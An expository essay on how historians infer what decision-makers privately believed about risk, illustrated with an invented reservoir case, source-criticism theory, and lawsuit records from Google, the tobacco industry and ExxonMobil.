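# How historians infer what decision-makers privately believed about risk, and what can be known of AI executives

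## What it means to know someone's private belief about a risk

Historians of war, industry and technology often try to establish whether people who went ahead with something dangerous thought at the time that it was dangerous. A government might order a blockade that could start a war, a manufacturer might keep a suspect product on sale, or a laboratory might run an experiment that nobody has run before. When harm follows or nearly follows, investigators, courts and the public want to know what the person in charge had expected. Historians draw evidence from letters, diaries, minutes, secret recordings, court papers, interviews and memoirs, and they have spent well over a century working out rules for using it. People now ask the same question about executives of artificial intelligence companies.

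The orders and the damage may look the same whether a leader saw a danger and accepted it or never saw it at all. If the leader accepted it, the fault lay in incentives or in the leader's willingness to take risks, and better warnings would probably have changed little. Otherwise, the fault lay somewhere in the flow of information.

### The five parts of a risk belief

A private risk belief is how likely and how serious a person thought a harm was at a given date, whatever they said in public. To state one completely, a historian has to specify whose belief it is, the date, the event the person had in mind (including how bad it would be), how likely the person thought it was, and the action that likelihood depended on. In probability notation, the person's likelihood on that date is written P(event | action), where the vertical bar means "given".

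An invented case shows why all five are necessary. Ruth Calder manages a reservoir below an unstable hillside. In March she thinks the slope has a 5 percent chance of sliding into the water within the year if she fills the reservoir to the brim, and a 0.5 percent chance if she stops ten metres lower. Her choice will depend on the spring rains, and she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she will fill it to the brim. Her overall estimate of the chance of a slide is therefore 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 percent. In May she fills it to the brim, and in August the slope slides.

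One historian finds a letter from March in which Calder put the chance of a slide at a little over one in a hundred, and concludes that she thought the danger remote. Another finds her notebook from the same week, which puts the chance at one in twenty, and concludes that she gambled with the valley. The letter gives her estimate before she had chosen a water level, and the notebook gives her estimate for the level she later chose. Both historians read their source correctly, and they disagree only because neither recorded which water level, if any, the estimate assumed. The notebook has the relevant figure for judging the decision in May, provided she had not changed her mind since March.

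The date and the event can cause the same problem. A reassuring survey in April might have lowered Calder's estimate. And if she thought a slide had a one in twenty chance of happening with the reservoir full, but that only one slide in ten would send a wave as far as the village, then she put the chance of deaths at half a percent. Anyone who writes that she accepted a one in twenty risk of catastrophe has overstated her estimate by a factor of ten.

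### Belief, knowledge, suspicion and acceptance

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a person can believe something without thinking about it at the moment, and the philosophers' term doesn't imply uncertainty, though the ordinary English word sometimes does. Speakers of many languages also often use "I believe that…" to mark a strong, almost religious conviction, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief*. A chairman who wrote "I believe the plant is safe" in a letter may have been hedging or expressing strong conviction, and a historian has to decide which from the rest of the letter.

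*Belief and acceptance* starts from the traditional account of knowledge as justified, true belief. On that account, to say "he knew the boiler would burst" is to claim that he believed it would, that it did, and that he had good grounds for his belief. Only the first of these is wholly about his state of mind. If an engineer has a firm, well-argued fear of an accident that never happens, nobody would say afterwards that the engineer knew it was coming, though the fear was just as real. When the outcome depended partly on luck, the most that anyone could have known beforehand was that harm had a certain chance of happening.

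Suspicion is weaker than belief, because someone who suspects a fault thinks the possibility worth checking but does not yet believe the fault exists. Acceptance is a different kind of attitude, because a person can accept a proposition as a premise for some purpose without believing it. An engineer may design a bridge for a flood she does not expect to see, and a general staff may plan against an invasion that most of its officers think unlikely. Philosophers still disagree about whether the theory of knowledge needs acceptance alongside belief or in place of it. Historians need the distinction because much office paperwork records what people accepted, which may differ from what they believed. An evacuation plan shows that somebody worked on the premise that there would be an accident, and a production schedule with no slack shows that somebody worked on the premise that there would be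 none, but neither document shows how likely anyone thought an accident was.

What a company knew is a separate question from what any one person in it believed. An engineer may hold a belief that the managing director never heard about. Courts have rules for attributing knowledge to a corporation, but they use them to assign responsibility, not to establish what any individual thought.

Conduct alone may not reveal a person's private belief. Dispositionalism, a family of theories, comes close to saying that it does, since it holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. A standard counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and wants to keep that opinion private. *Full & Partial Belief* discusses much the same example and gives the answer of formal epistemologists, who model belief mathematically.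 They hold that conduct reflects a person's entire system of beliefs and perhaps desires, and that a single belief may have no visible effect on it.

A leader who weighs risks rationally goes ahead when the expected gain exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. If the loss would be ten times the gain, going ahead implies only that the leader put the probability below 10 percent. The leader could have believed it was 9 percent or one in a million. The decision therefore gives an upper limit on the probability the leader had in mind, and working out even that limit requires knowing how the leader valued the gain and the loss.

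A decision-maker may also never have had a specific probability in mind. Sturgeon observes that we ordinarily think of belief in two ways, sometimes as believing, disbelieving or suspending judgment, and sometimes as having more or less confidence. *On Believing and Being Convinced* similarly distinguishes outright states from states that come in degrees. A busy minister may have formed only a coarse opinion, such as that war was "possible". Others hold no stable opinion at all. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers people who sincerely assert something but are disposed to act against it. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. A director who sincerely calls a plant a death trap but willingly moves their family next door to it would be such a case. Critics have answered that a middling degree of confidence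 might describe these people just as well.

Whichever side is right, a number first recorded thirty years later deserves caution. If Calder had only ever thought "it might go, but probably not this year", and an interviewer pressed her in old age for a percentage, her "ten percent" would be more exact than anything she thought at the time. Historians can often recover comparisons more reliably than numbers. They may be able to show that she worried more about drought than about the slope, or that she turned down an expensive drainage scheme, and can report this without inventing a probability.

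### Source criticism

Source criticism is the historian's routine of asking who made a record, when, for whom, with what knowledge and with what motive. Langlois and Seignobos, two teachers at the Sorbonne, gave it a classic statement in *Introduction to the Study of History*, a manual that appeared in English in 1898. In their account, external criticism establishes who wrote a document, when and where, and whether the author copied it from something else. Internal criticism examines the contents to work out what the author meant, then whether the author believed it, and then whether the author was in a position to be right. "What an author expresses is not always what he believed," they write, and what he believed did not always happen.

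Langlois and Seignobos thought that what an author believed rarely mattered for its own sake, because they wanted facts about the outside world and the author was only a means of getting them. Anyone studying private beliefs about risk wants to know what the author believed, and often doesn't need to know whether the belief was true. For example, a factory owner who wildly misjudged a hazard is still a good source on what they believed about it.

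In their view, establishing an external fact takes several independent observations, but a single document is enough to establish that an idea existed. Somebody must have had the idea in mind, even if the person who signed the document had copied a formula without understanding it. So one memo about a possible explosion shows that the possibility had occurred to someone by that date. To judge whether the writer thought an explosion likely, historians also have to consider the writer's motives.

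People tend to misstate things when they stand to gain, when an official form obliges them to report that everything was normal, when they favour or dislike some group, when their vanity is at stake, when they want to please the public, and when they want a better story. Documents about risk contain examples of nearly all of these. A head of department who needs money may exaggerate a hazard, an inspector may record a routine result because the form requires one, and a retired minister may remember a crisis as closer to disaster than it was because that improves the memoir. Historians have to assess each statement separately, since an author may be careful about a temperature reading and careless or dishonest in the reassurance that follows it.

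They warn that a sincere tone proves nothing, because a habitual liar can sound more sincere than an honest person who is undecided. Historians can treat a statement that damages its author as probably sincere only if they know that the author regarded it as damaging. Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, and a later reader could easily mistake the boast for a confession. Answers to questions need special care because every question suggests at least the form of its answer, as when an interviewer asks for odds and is given odds.

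In *The Historian's Craft*, left unfinished at his death in 1944, the medievalist Marc Bloch divides evidence into two kinds. The first is testimony that people meant to give, such as the histories of Herodotus or a marshal's memoirs. The second is traces left by "witnesses in spite of themselves", such as the kitchen refuse that lake-dwellers threw into the water or the business letters of a merchant house in Lucca. Historians had come to trust the second kind more and more, and Bloch thought they were right. He suggests that anyone would give up all the newspapers of 1938 or 1939 for a few secret chancery papers or confidential reports by military chiefs.

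Bloch recognizes that secret papers can be dishonest, since ambassadors lie in their dispatches. But an ambassador who lied to his foreign minister was not trying to fool historians, and a historian who works out what he wanted from the minister can allow for the lie. For beliefs about risk, the unintended evidence might be an insurance policy, an order for spare parts, or a test that someone scheduled and then quietly cancelled. Bloch also reads deliberate testimony for what its authors reveal unintentionally. He finds most early medieval lives of saints worthless as evidence about the saints but invaluable on how people lived and thought at the time of writing. Similarly, a historian may learn little about the hazard from a company's safety brochure but quite a lot about which fears the author expected readers to have.

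This evidence is useful only to a historian who has decided what to ask. Bloch notes that there were plenty of flints in the gravels of the Somme long before Boucher de Perthes thought to ask what they could show, and the study of prehistory could begin only then. The five parts of a risk belief give the historian a set of questions, and many documents that look damning at first contain answers to only two or three of them.

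### Before and after the outcome

A contemporaneous source is a record made at the time of the events, before anyone knew the outcome. Retrospective testimony is an account that someone gives after learning the outcome, in an interview, a memoir or a courtroom. Even an account written soon after the events is retrospective if its author knew the outcome. If Calder wrote in her diary on the evening of the slide that she had been uneasy all week, the entry is retrospective evidence of her unease, because she already knew about the slide.

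Langlois and Seignobos told historians to treat memoirs with special distrust, and held that the only exact observation is one recorded at once. Memoirists may lie, but even honest ones can misremember what they believed, because people who know how things turned out tend to recall having thought that outcome more likely than they did. Psychologists have measured this tendency, called hindsight bias, in experiments. A source written at the time avoids hindsight bias but not the other faults, since its author had superiors to satisfy and budgets to defend. *Marc Bloch's philosophy of history* (2020) notes that Bloch questioned the privileged position of contemporary documents and narratives, and wanted historians to also study ruins, inscriptions and place names.

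Historians, like their witnesses, can mistakenly credit past actors with knowledge that came later. Knowing the outcome leads them to the one memo in five hundred that mentioned the slope, and makes the accident look probable because it happened. Bloch points out that, strictly, chance has no place in the past, where the only uncertainty is in our memory of events. To speak of a past event's probability, the historian has to go back to the eve of the event and estimate the chances as they stood then. Bloch wanted this for deciding whether a doubtful event had taken place, and thought that asking the odds of an event known to have happened was little better than a parlour game. But the exercise is useful for studying beliefs about risk, because the person under study was estimating those chances at the time, and the estimate is itself something that happened.

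The philosopher R. G. Collingwood made a related point about a man who will not cross the mountains because he fears the devils in them. Collingwood called it folly for a historian to preach at the man across the centuries that there are no devils (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood*, 2006). The man acted in the situation as he understood it, and "wrong ways of thinking are just as much historical facts as right ones". Likewise, an engineer who was certain that a vessel could not burst made decisions without considering that it might, however foolish that certainty looks now. The historian Quentin Skinner set a similar limit in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969): nobody can describe an agent's action in terms that the agent could not have understood as a description of it. By that rule, a historian cannot say that a mill owner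 who burned coal in 1800 disregarded the risk of global warming.

### Whether a historian can recover an intention from a text

Sceptics doubt that a text gives access to its author's mind. Hans-Georg Gadamer held that each reader's horizon fuses with that of the text, so that the past is understood differently every time. Hayden White, Frank Ankersmit and Keith Jenkins stressed that every historian sees the past through the concepts and assumptions of a particular culture. W. V. Quine denied that even translation has a determinate right answer. If they are right, someone reading Calder's notebook in 1980 and someone reading it in 2020 will reach different views of what he believed. The worry is less serious for a bare "one in twenty" than for a philosophical treatise, but it does apply to words like "serious" and "acceptable", which fill the documents that historians of risk have to use.

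Collingwood thought historians could, in principle, know what people in the past believed. He argued that an action has an outside, such as Caesar's body crossing the Rubicon, and an inside, such as Caesar's defiance of Republican law. The historian understands the inside by re-enacting the thought. Critics attacked this as telepathy, but the argument depends on a distinction between an act of thinking, which belongs to one person at one moment, and its content, which two people can share. Someone who follows Plato's argument with understanding goes through Plato's own argument, not merely one like it.

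The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats Collingwood's idea of re-enactment as a claim about what history studies, not as a method of empathy. Boucher (2023) thinks he can also be read as offering a method. On the first reading, Collingwood assures historians that beliefs can be known but gives them no procedure for finding them. Another objection is that he makes people too rational. Dread, boredom and the habit of looking away from danger all affect how people treat it, but none of them is an argument that a historian could think through again.

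Skinner offers a procedure, and he rejects the idea of imagining oneself in other people's place. In "Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts", a chapter of his *Visions of Politics*, he borrows the example of a policeman who tells a skater that the ice on one part of a pond is very thin. Besides saying something meaningful, the policeman is warning the skater, and his words may also frighten or amuse the skater. Skinner wants historians to identify what the speaker was doing in saying the words, in this case warning, which J. L. Austin called the illocutionary act. They are to do this by looking at the argument the speaker was joining. When Machiavelli wrote that mercenary armies undermine liberty, he was endorsing a commonplace if his contemporaries generally agreed and correcting them if they did not. Skinner holds that an intention to communicate must be publicly legible,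 because others have to be able to recognise it.

The method works fairly well on office papers. The statement "The seals are within tolerance" is routine if everyone on the circulation list already thought so, but it is a refusal if the chief engineer had asked for a shutdown the day before.

The philosopher Martin Hollis objected that this shows only that an intention fits the utterance, not that the author had it. Skinner allows that an utterance can carry a force its author never intended. An engineer who submits the monthly table of crack widths may seem, after the collapse, to have been raising the alarm when he meant only to file the required report. To establish the intention, Skinner proposes that the historian check whether the author held the beliefs it requires, whether the author had a motive, and whether it is consistent with the rest of what the author said and recommended.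 Motives need careful handling because, as John Keane remarks in *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, the intentions people profess may be their genuine motives or rationalisations that make an action look legitimate.

Even when the checks succeed, they establish only what a speaker intended, which is different from what he believed about the risk. If the policeman's warning is sincere, it implies that he thinks the ice is dangerous, but not whether he puts the chance of its breaking at one in twenty or one in two. The warning may also be insincere, because he may only want the pond empty before his shift ends. To find out, a historian would look at when the shift ended, what he wrote in the station log, and whether he let his own children skate there that afternoon.

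## Internal documents released through lawsuits

Much of what historians know about companies' private discussions comes from lawsuits. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a firm has to give its opponents papers that its staff wrote for one another. Most of these are contemporaneous sources, and many are the kind of unintended evidence that Bloch valued. But employees, lawyers and judges have all removed some papers before historians see the rest.

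Suppose the families below Ruth Calder's reservoir sue the water company after the slide. In February a surveyor had noticed cracks in the hillside and thought of sending Calder a memo. A historian will read that memo only if the surveyor wrote it, the company kept it, its lawyers found it and handed it over, and somebody made it public and stored it where a researcher could find it. Some kinds of document are more likely than others to pass all these steps, so the records historians see are not a random sample of those that existed. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

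### Whether anyone writes it down

An employee who expects lawyers to read a memo one day may word it carefully, or may phone instead. Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* recounts that Google's staff used an internal chat system every day, with history off by default for one-to-one chats. In a motion for sanctions, the Justice Department told a court that Google permanently deleted chats with history off after 24 hours, but generally kept those with history on for 30 days to 18 months. Google let employees control the history setting even after the government had sued.

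Some people at Google used chat to avoid leaving evidence. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* lists training material that advised staff with something sensitive to say to chat "off the record" instead of emailing, because Google would not retain the chat. It also lists a request from the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn off a group chat's history. PYMNTS traces the practice to a 2008 memo by Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, and reports that insiders called it "Vegas mode".

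Three federal judges have criticised Google for this. In March 2023 James Donato ruled that Google had intentionally destroyed chats and "fell strikingly short" of its duties (Reuters, *US court sanctions Google for deleting evidence in antitrust cases*, 2023). He thought it proportionate to let a jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. Leonie Brinkema wrote of a "systematic disregard" of the rules on destroying evidence (Edelman, *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*). Amit Mehta, who found in August 2024 that Google was a monopolist, was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. But he imposed no sanctions, because he could decide liability without presuming anything about the lost chats (ABA Journal, *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*). A historian who wants to know what Google's managers thought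 can't set the lost chats aside in the same way.

A request to turn chat history off is mainly evidence of what the writer believed about lawsuits. It suggests that the writer expected outsiders to read the conversation and thought it might look bad to them. The writer may have thought the conduct harmful, or only that a hostile lawyer could make it sound harmful. The messages that survive are also harder to interpret. Hausfeld's *United States v. Google* reports that, since the US government's case against Microsoft, various publications have recommended that companies train staff to avoid language that arouses antitrust suspicion. If employees were trained this way, calm emails are weak evidence that they were not worried.

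### Whether it survives

Companies routinely discard documents, usually for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Once a suit starts or looks likely, they must preserve anything relevant, which they normally do by sending staff an instruction called a legal hold. Documents about a hazard are most vulnerable in the years before that, when managers may already fear a suit but no hold protects the files.

Rolah McCabe, an Australian smoker with lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's local subsidiary, which had adopted a "Document Retention Policy" in 1985. According to the *Case Note* (2002) on the litigation, the policy's purpose was to destroy documents, not retain them. In March 2002 Justice Eames of the Supreme Court of Victoria found that the company had destroyed documents to deny plaintiffs a fair trial, and that the company and its solicitors, Clayton Utz, had subverted discovery. According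 to Tobacco Control Laws' *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited*, he struck out the defence and left a jury to decide only the damages, which it set at $687,560.

The Court of Appeal overturned his decision that December. Its judges agreed that the company had failed to comply with discovery, but they did not agree that the harm to McCabe justified striking out the defence, as Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002) explains. They also preferred an "innocent" explanation of the policy, according to Tobacco in Australia. Clayton Utz maintained that its solicitors had only reviewed the policy and advised on its legal consequences.

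Frederick Gulson, a former solicitor at the company, later testified to the opposite before Jim Curtis, a judge of the New South Wales Dust Diseases Tribunal. He said the company had designed the policy so that it could shred potentially damaging papers. According to SourceWatch's *British American Tobacco's 'Document Retention Policy'*, Curtis found that the company had developed the policy "in furtherance of the commission of a fraud", though nobody had contested Gulson's evidence.

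Judges thus read the same policy in opposite ways, and its wording fits either reading. To choose between them, a historian would want to know whether the firm shredded damaging reports but kept harmless ones of the same age, and whether it shredded more around the time of lawsuits. Even proof of selective shredding would show only that someone thought the papers could hurt the firm in court. A lawyer can think that about a scientist's report while believing the scientist was wrong about cancer.

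Documents can also disappear after a court orders them preserved. In 1999 a US court ordered the parties in the government's racketeering case against the tobacco industry, heard by Judge Gladys Kessler, to keep relevant records. Philip Morris continued deleting emails for at least two years. *Judge Fines Philip Morris $2.75 Million for E-Mail Destruction* (Corr, 2004) reported that the deletions involved eleven employees in some of the company's most senior posts.

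Besides imposing the fine, Kessler barred testimony from employees who had broken the company's own retention rules. But she refused to infer that the emails had been damaging, according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2004). She said nobody could know what value, if any, they would have had to the government's case, and Philip Morris called the loss inadvertent (Convenience Store News, *Philip Morris Fined for Deleting E-Mails*). The missing emails belonged to the people whose beliefs a historian of the company would most want to know.

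### Whether the other side gets it, and the public

Next, the company's lawyers choose whose files to search and set aside whatever they think is covered by privilege, the legal right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer. If the surveyor emails Calder about the cracks, the families' lawyers will probably get the email. They probably won't get one in which he asks the company's solicitor who would be liable for a slide, though he may well be franker in that email.

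Firms can abuse this right. In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had broken racketeering law, and found that they had repeatedly made improper claims of privilege to keep documents from plaintiffs. She also found that over roughly fifty years "different Defendants, at different times" had suppressed research and destroyed documents, including scientific reports, to maintain their public positions and protect themselves from lawsuits and regulation. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces part of that finding. Because the finding covers different defendants at different times, it doesn't show that any particular executive took part.

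During that case the companies withdrew many privilege claims when challenged, and the court rejected others. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* holds the papers released as a result, so historians can see some of what the companies had withheld. These papers may not be typical of the withheld material, since government lawyers presumably challenged the claims that looked weakest.

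Courts often let companies mark the documents they hand over in a lawsuit as confidential. Outsiders then see a document only if a lawyer attaches it to a filing or uses it as an exhibit, and the judge doesn't seal it. Lawyers choose exhibits to win, so the families' lawyers would pick the surveyor's memo, and the company's lawyers would pick any reassuring survey they could find. Neither side would use the thirty routine monthly reports that show how the office usually talked about the slope. Anyone working only from exhibits, such as those in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, has to allow for this selection.

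### The tobacco archive

The tobacco archive at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is less skewed by the choice of exhibits, because settlements forced the companies to make public most of the documents they had produced. The archive began on 12 May 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a professor there, received about 4,000 leaked pages of internal documents of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson from someone using the name "Mr. Butts". The company released a similar number of pages to counter them, but Glantz (2021), in *Tobacco documents*, recalls that these filled gaps and made the record even more damning. Brown & Williamson sued to stop the university from circulating the papers and lost. Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, counts 1,381 documents in the original collection.

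Most of the other documents came from lawsuits. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, its attorney general, Hubert "Skip" Humphrey, broke with precedent by insisting that they make public the millions of pages the state had obtained in discovery. The companies had to put these in two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, a settlement with 46 other attorneys general that year required the US companies to post their documents online, and Kessler's ruling required them to publish what they produced in smoking and health cases until 2021.

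When that obligation ended, the archive held 15,022,232 tobacco documents. According to Glantz's *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, it held 20 million by 2026, and UCSF had posted 4.9 million from the e-cigarette maker Juul. Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* reported that the whole library, which also covers drugs, chemicals, food and fossil fuels, had passed 26 million documents.

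The archive has large gaps. It mostly covers firms that have been sued, so *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* had no such files to draw on for Imperial Tobacco, JTI or Swedish Match. For the same reason, the research behind *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* had limited access to papers from British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary. Many documents remain closed as privileged, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a 2018 paper on Philip Morris. British American Tobacco made even its open papers hard to use. UCSF (2004) complained that the company severely restricted access at Guildford and refused to supply documents electronically.

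Nobody can read 20 million documents, so researchers usually do a snowball search. For *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'*, one researcher first searched for the phrase "Americans with Disabilities Act", then examined documents with neighbouring Bates numbers, the sequential numbers that parties stamp on every page they produce. The researcher next searched for people, organisations and lawsuits mentioned in the documents already found, and stopped at about 5,300 documents, when nothing new appeared.

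Keyword searches of these documents depend on guessing the writers' vocabulary. *Smuggling as the "key to a combined market"* lists euphemisms, such as "transit" and "duty not paid", that anyone looking for smuggling in British American Tobacco's files has to try. Searches also favour people who wrote about a subject over colleagues who never did. A search for "addiction" can't distinguish an executive who gave it no thought from one who worried about it constantly but discussed it only in conversation. In a collection this large, a few alarming memos would turn up even if nearly everyone in the industry had been complacent.

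*Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which draws on about 1,000 documents, describes its findings as probably conservative because tobacco companies had destroyed documents. That is reasonable for a history of what organisations did, since the lost documents could only add to the list of activities. The same reasoning doesn't apply to what people believed, because a lost memo might have recorded doubt about the hazard as easily as fear of it.

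### From a document to a person

Suppose the surveyor's memo reaches a historian, and that it puts the chance of a slide at one in ten. If he wrote it himself, it is good evidence of what he thought in February, though his motives may have shaped what he wrote. Calder's name on the distribution list shows that somebody meant her to have the memo, but that isn't yet evidence of what she thought. To show that she read it, a historian would look for her handwriting in the margin, a reply, minutes of a meeting where she discussed it, or a later letter of hers that repeats one of its figures.

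Showing that she agreed with the memo takes more evidence. A reply of "Thanks, very helpful" would show only that she had probably opened it. She might have read every word and dismissed the surveyor as an alarmist who had predicted slides at two other reservoirs. "I had not realised it was this bad" would be much better evidence, as would an order the following week to move the pumping station off the valley floor, if nothing else explained it. Silence is hard to interpret, because managers ignore memos they agree with as well as memos they don't.

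Lawyers can fill some of these gaps by showing Calder the memo at a deposition, where she would answer questions under oath before trial, and asking whether she read it. But she would be answering after the fact and with a great deal to lose. Even an honest "I don't recall" would not show whether she had read the memo in February.

Authorship can also mislead. Staff draft letters that executives sign, and lawyers revise them. A signature shows that an executive was willing to send the letter, but it is weaker evidence that the executive believed what it said.

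### What courts ask about knowledge

Courts also have to decide what people knew, but their tests differ from the historian's question. Actual knowledge means that the person was aware of the relevant fact, and a jury may infer this from circumstances without a confession. The US Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness, set out in the 2011 patent case Global-Tech v. SEB, requires that the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

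If Calder cancelled a survey because she did not want the result on file, whether she met the test would depend on how likely she thought it was that the slope was unstable. She would meet it if she thought this very probable, but probably not if she thought there was one chance in twenty, which is hardly a high probability. Yet one chance in twenty of burying a village is an enormous risk, and a historian would want to report that she believed it and went ahead. The legal category leaves out the many dangerous decisions people make when they think the probability of harm is moderate.

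Some courts have pooled what different employees knew. In 1987, a federal appeals court held that the Bank of New England's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Under that approach, if the surveyor knew about the cracks, a hydrologist knew that a full reservoir would soak the cracked layer, and an operations clerk knew of the plan to fill it, the water company would be treated as knowing all three facts. This stops companies from escaping liability by dividing information among employees, but it can also attribute to a company a conclusion that none of its employees had reached.

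Historians also need a lower standard of proof than criminal prosecutors, who must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. A historian can still reasonably think that someone was probably lying even if prosecutors failed to convict that person or never brought charges.

### The tobacco executives' testimony of 1994

In April 1994 the heads of seven US tobacco companies testified under oath to a congressional subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* names the witnesses, who included William Campbell of Philip Morris and Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson. The executives had strong reasons not to concede that nicotine was addictive. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), they had come largely to answer growing reports that the industry manipulated nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. Food and Drug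 Administration officials had also recently claimed the power to regulate cigarettes.

The Brown & Williamson papers leaked within weeks. They suggested that top executives at the company and its parent had known by the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive, and the apparent contradiction led the Justice Department to open a criminal inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*. Investigators later widened it to examine whether executives had systematically made false or misleading statements to Congress and government agencies. About a dozen tobacco employees were subpoenaed to testify before a grand jury, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry* reported. Prosecutors never charged the seven executives with perjury.

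A common explanation for why the tobacco executives were not prosecuted for perjury is that they had said "believe" in their testimony. Anne Landman, who edited a wiki on the industry, gave this explanation in SourceWatch's *Portal Talk:Tobacco* (2009) and added that US law cannot punish people for their beliefs. A wiki discussion page is weak evidence of prosecutors' reasons, and her legal point is too simple. The federal perjury statute applies to witnesses who wilfully state under oath something they do not believe to be true, so lying about one's own belief can be perjury.

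Because Campbell testified to a belief, his statement was false only if he did not hold that belief in April 1994, regardless of whether nicotine is addictive. Had he testified that nicotine "is not addictive", pharmacologists could have helped to show that the statement was false, and prosecutors would then have had to show that he knew it. Papers from another company in the early 1960s are very indirect evidence of what Campbell believed in 1994. They are more relevant to Sandefur, who ran that company, but a historian would still need to show that he had read them or had learned the same thing elsewhere.

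The word "believe" also came from the question. Congressman Ron Wyden asked each man in turn whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. So their matching answers don't show that they had agreed on the wording beforehand, though they may have.

The word "addictive" was also ambiguous. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that Philip Morris's scientists consistently thought that addiction had several causes and that factors other than the drug's pharmacology mattered at least as much as nicotine. An executive they briefed might have sincerely denied that nicotine by itself was addictive, or he might equally have known that it was addictive in the sense Congress meant and used the scientists' broader definition as cover.

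*Tobacco Under Oath* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 1998) compared the testimony with the released papers and concluded that the companies' representatives had been "at best, disingenuous and, at worst, lying". Only lying would support a perjury case. The drafts and briefing notes that the executives used to prepare would be better evidence than the old research files, but lawyers probably helped write them, and the companies could then claim privilege.

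By 1998 none of the seven executives still held his post. Several of their successors agreed before Congress that nicotine was addictive, according to Nautilus. The industry was by then trying to repair its reputation and wanted Congress to approve a legal settlement, so the new answers may reflect a change in what it was in the industry's interest to admit. We can't tell from them what Campbell or Sandefur had believed four years earlier.

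### ExxonMobil's documents on climate change

Selective quotation from company papers can support almost any story. ExxonMobil had accused journalists of relying on "deliberately cherry-picked statements" and had challenged the public to read all the documents. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) coded 187 documents by whether each acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans. These included the papers the company had offered in its defence and its "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of editorials, from the New York Times.

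| Type of document | Coded | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Mixed or doubting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 8 (17%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 12 (34%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 (88%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 percent) expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had contributed to climate science while misleading the public about it.

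The 80 percent figure for internal documents excludes some early doubts. Supran and Oreskes disregarded doubts that warming was happening in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts that humans were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the UN's climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years. With those doubts included, only 17 percent of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming without also doubting it, 22 percent only doubted it, and 61 percent did both. Excluding them makes sense for judging whether a company misled people, since a firm that shares scientists' doubts isn't deceiving anyone. But it removes evidence of what people at the company privately believed, which includes doubts that were reasonable at the time.

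In a 1982 briefing, Exxon's staff wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but also gave a best estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1 °C. These statements are consistent, because the first is about whether anyone could yet detect warming and the second is about what a doubling would do.

ExxonMobil replied to the study by pointing to a handful of sentences in two advertorials. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, answered that both advertorials were already in their sample and that the company was now the one cherry-picking. Coding every document in a defined set guards against researchers choosing the documents that suit them, but it can't undo choices other people made earlier. InsideClimate News, whose reporters were investigating what Exxon knew, had published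 28 of the 32 internal documents, and the company had offered 22 in its own defence, many of them the same ones. Nobody can tell from these documents how often Exxon's staff discussed climate change, or in what tone.

ExxonMobil then hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study. She objected that the authors had coded the documents themselves and knew what they were looking for, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf also criticised the selection of documents and the treatment of Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999, as a single company. Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, drew on her review in a comment in the journal that had published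 the study.

Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, stressed that the company had paid for Swarup's report and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. They also noted that she had not challenged their findings about the 187 documents. The payment is a reason to check her arguments, but it doesn't refute them, and the reply doesn't address blind coding. Supran and Oreskes had agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of a random subset of documents, but two people who share an expectation can agree and both be biased. Still, only a very large bias could produce a gap as wide as the one between 80 and 12 percent.

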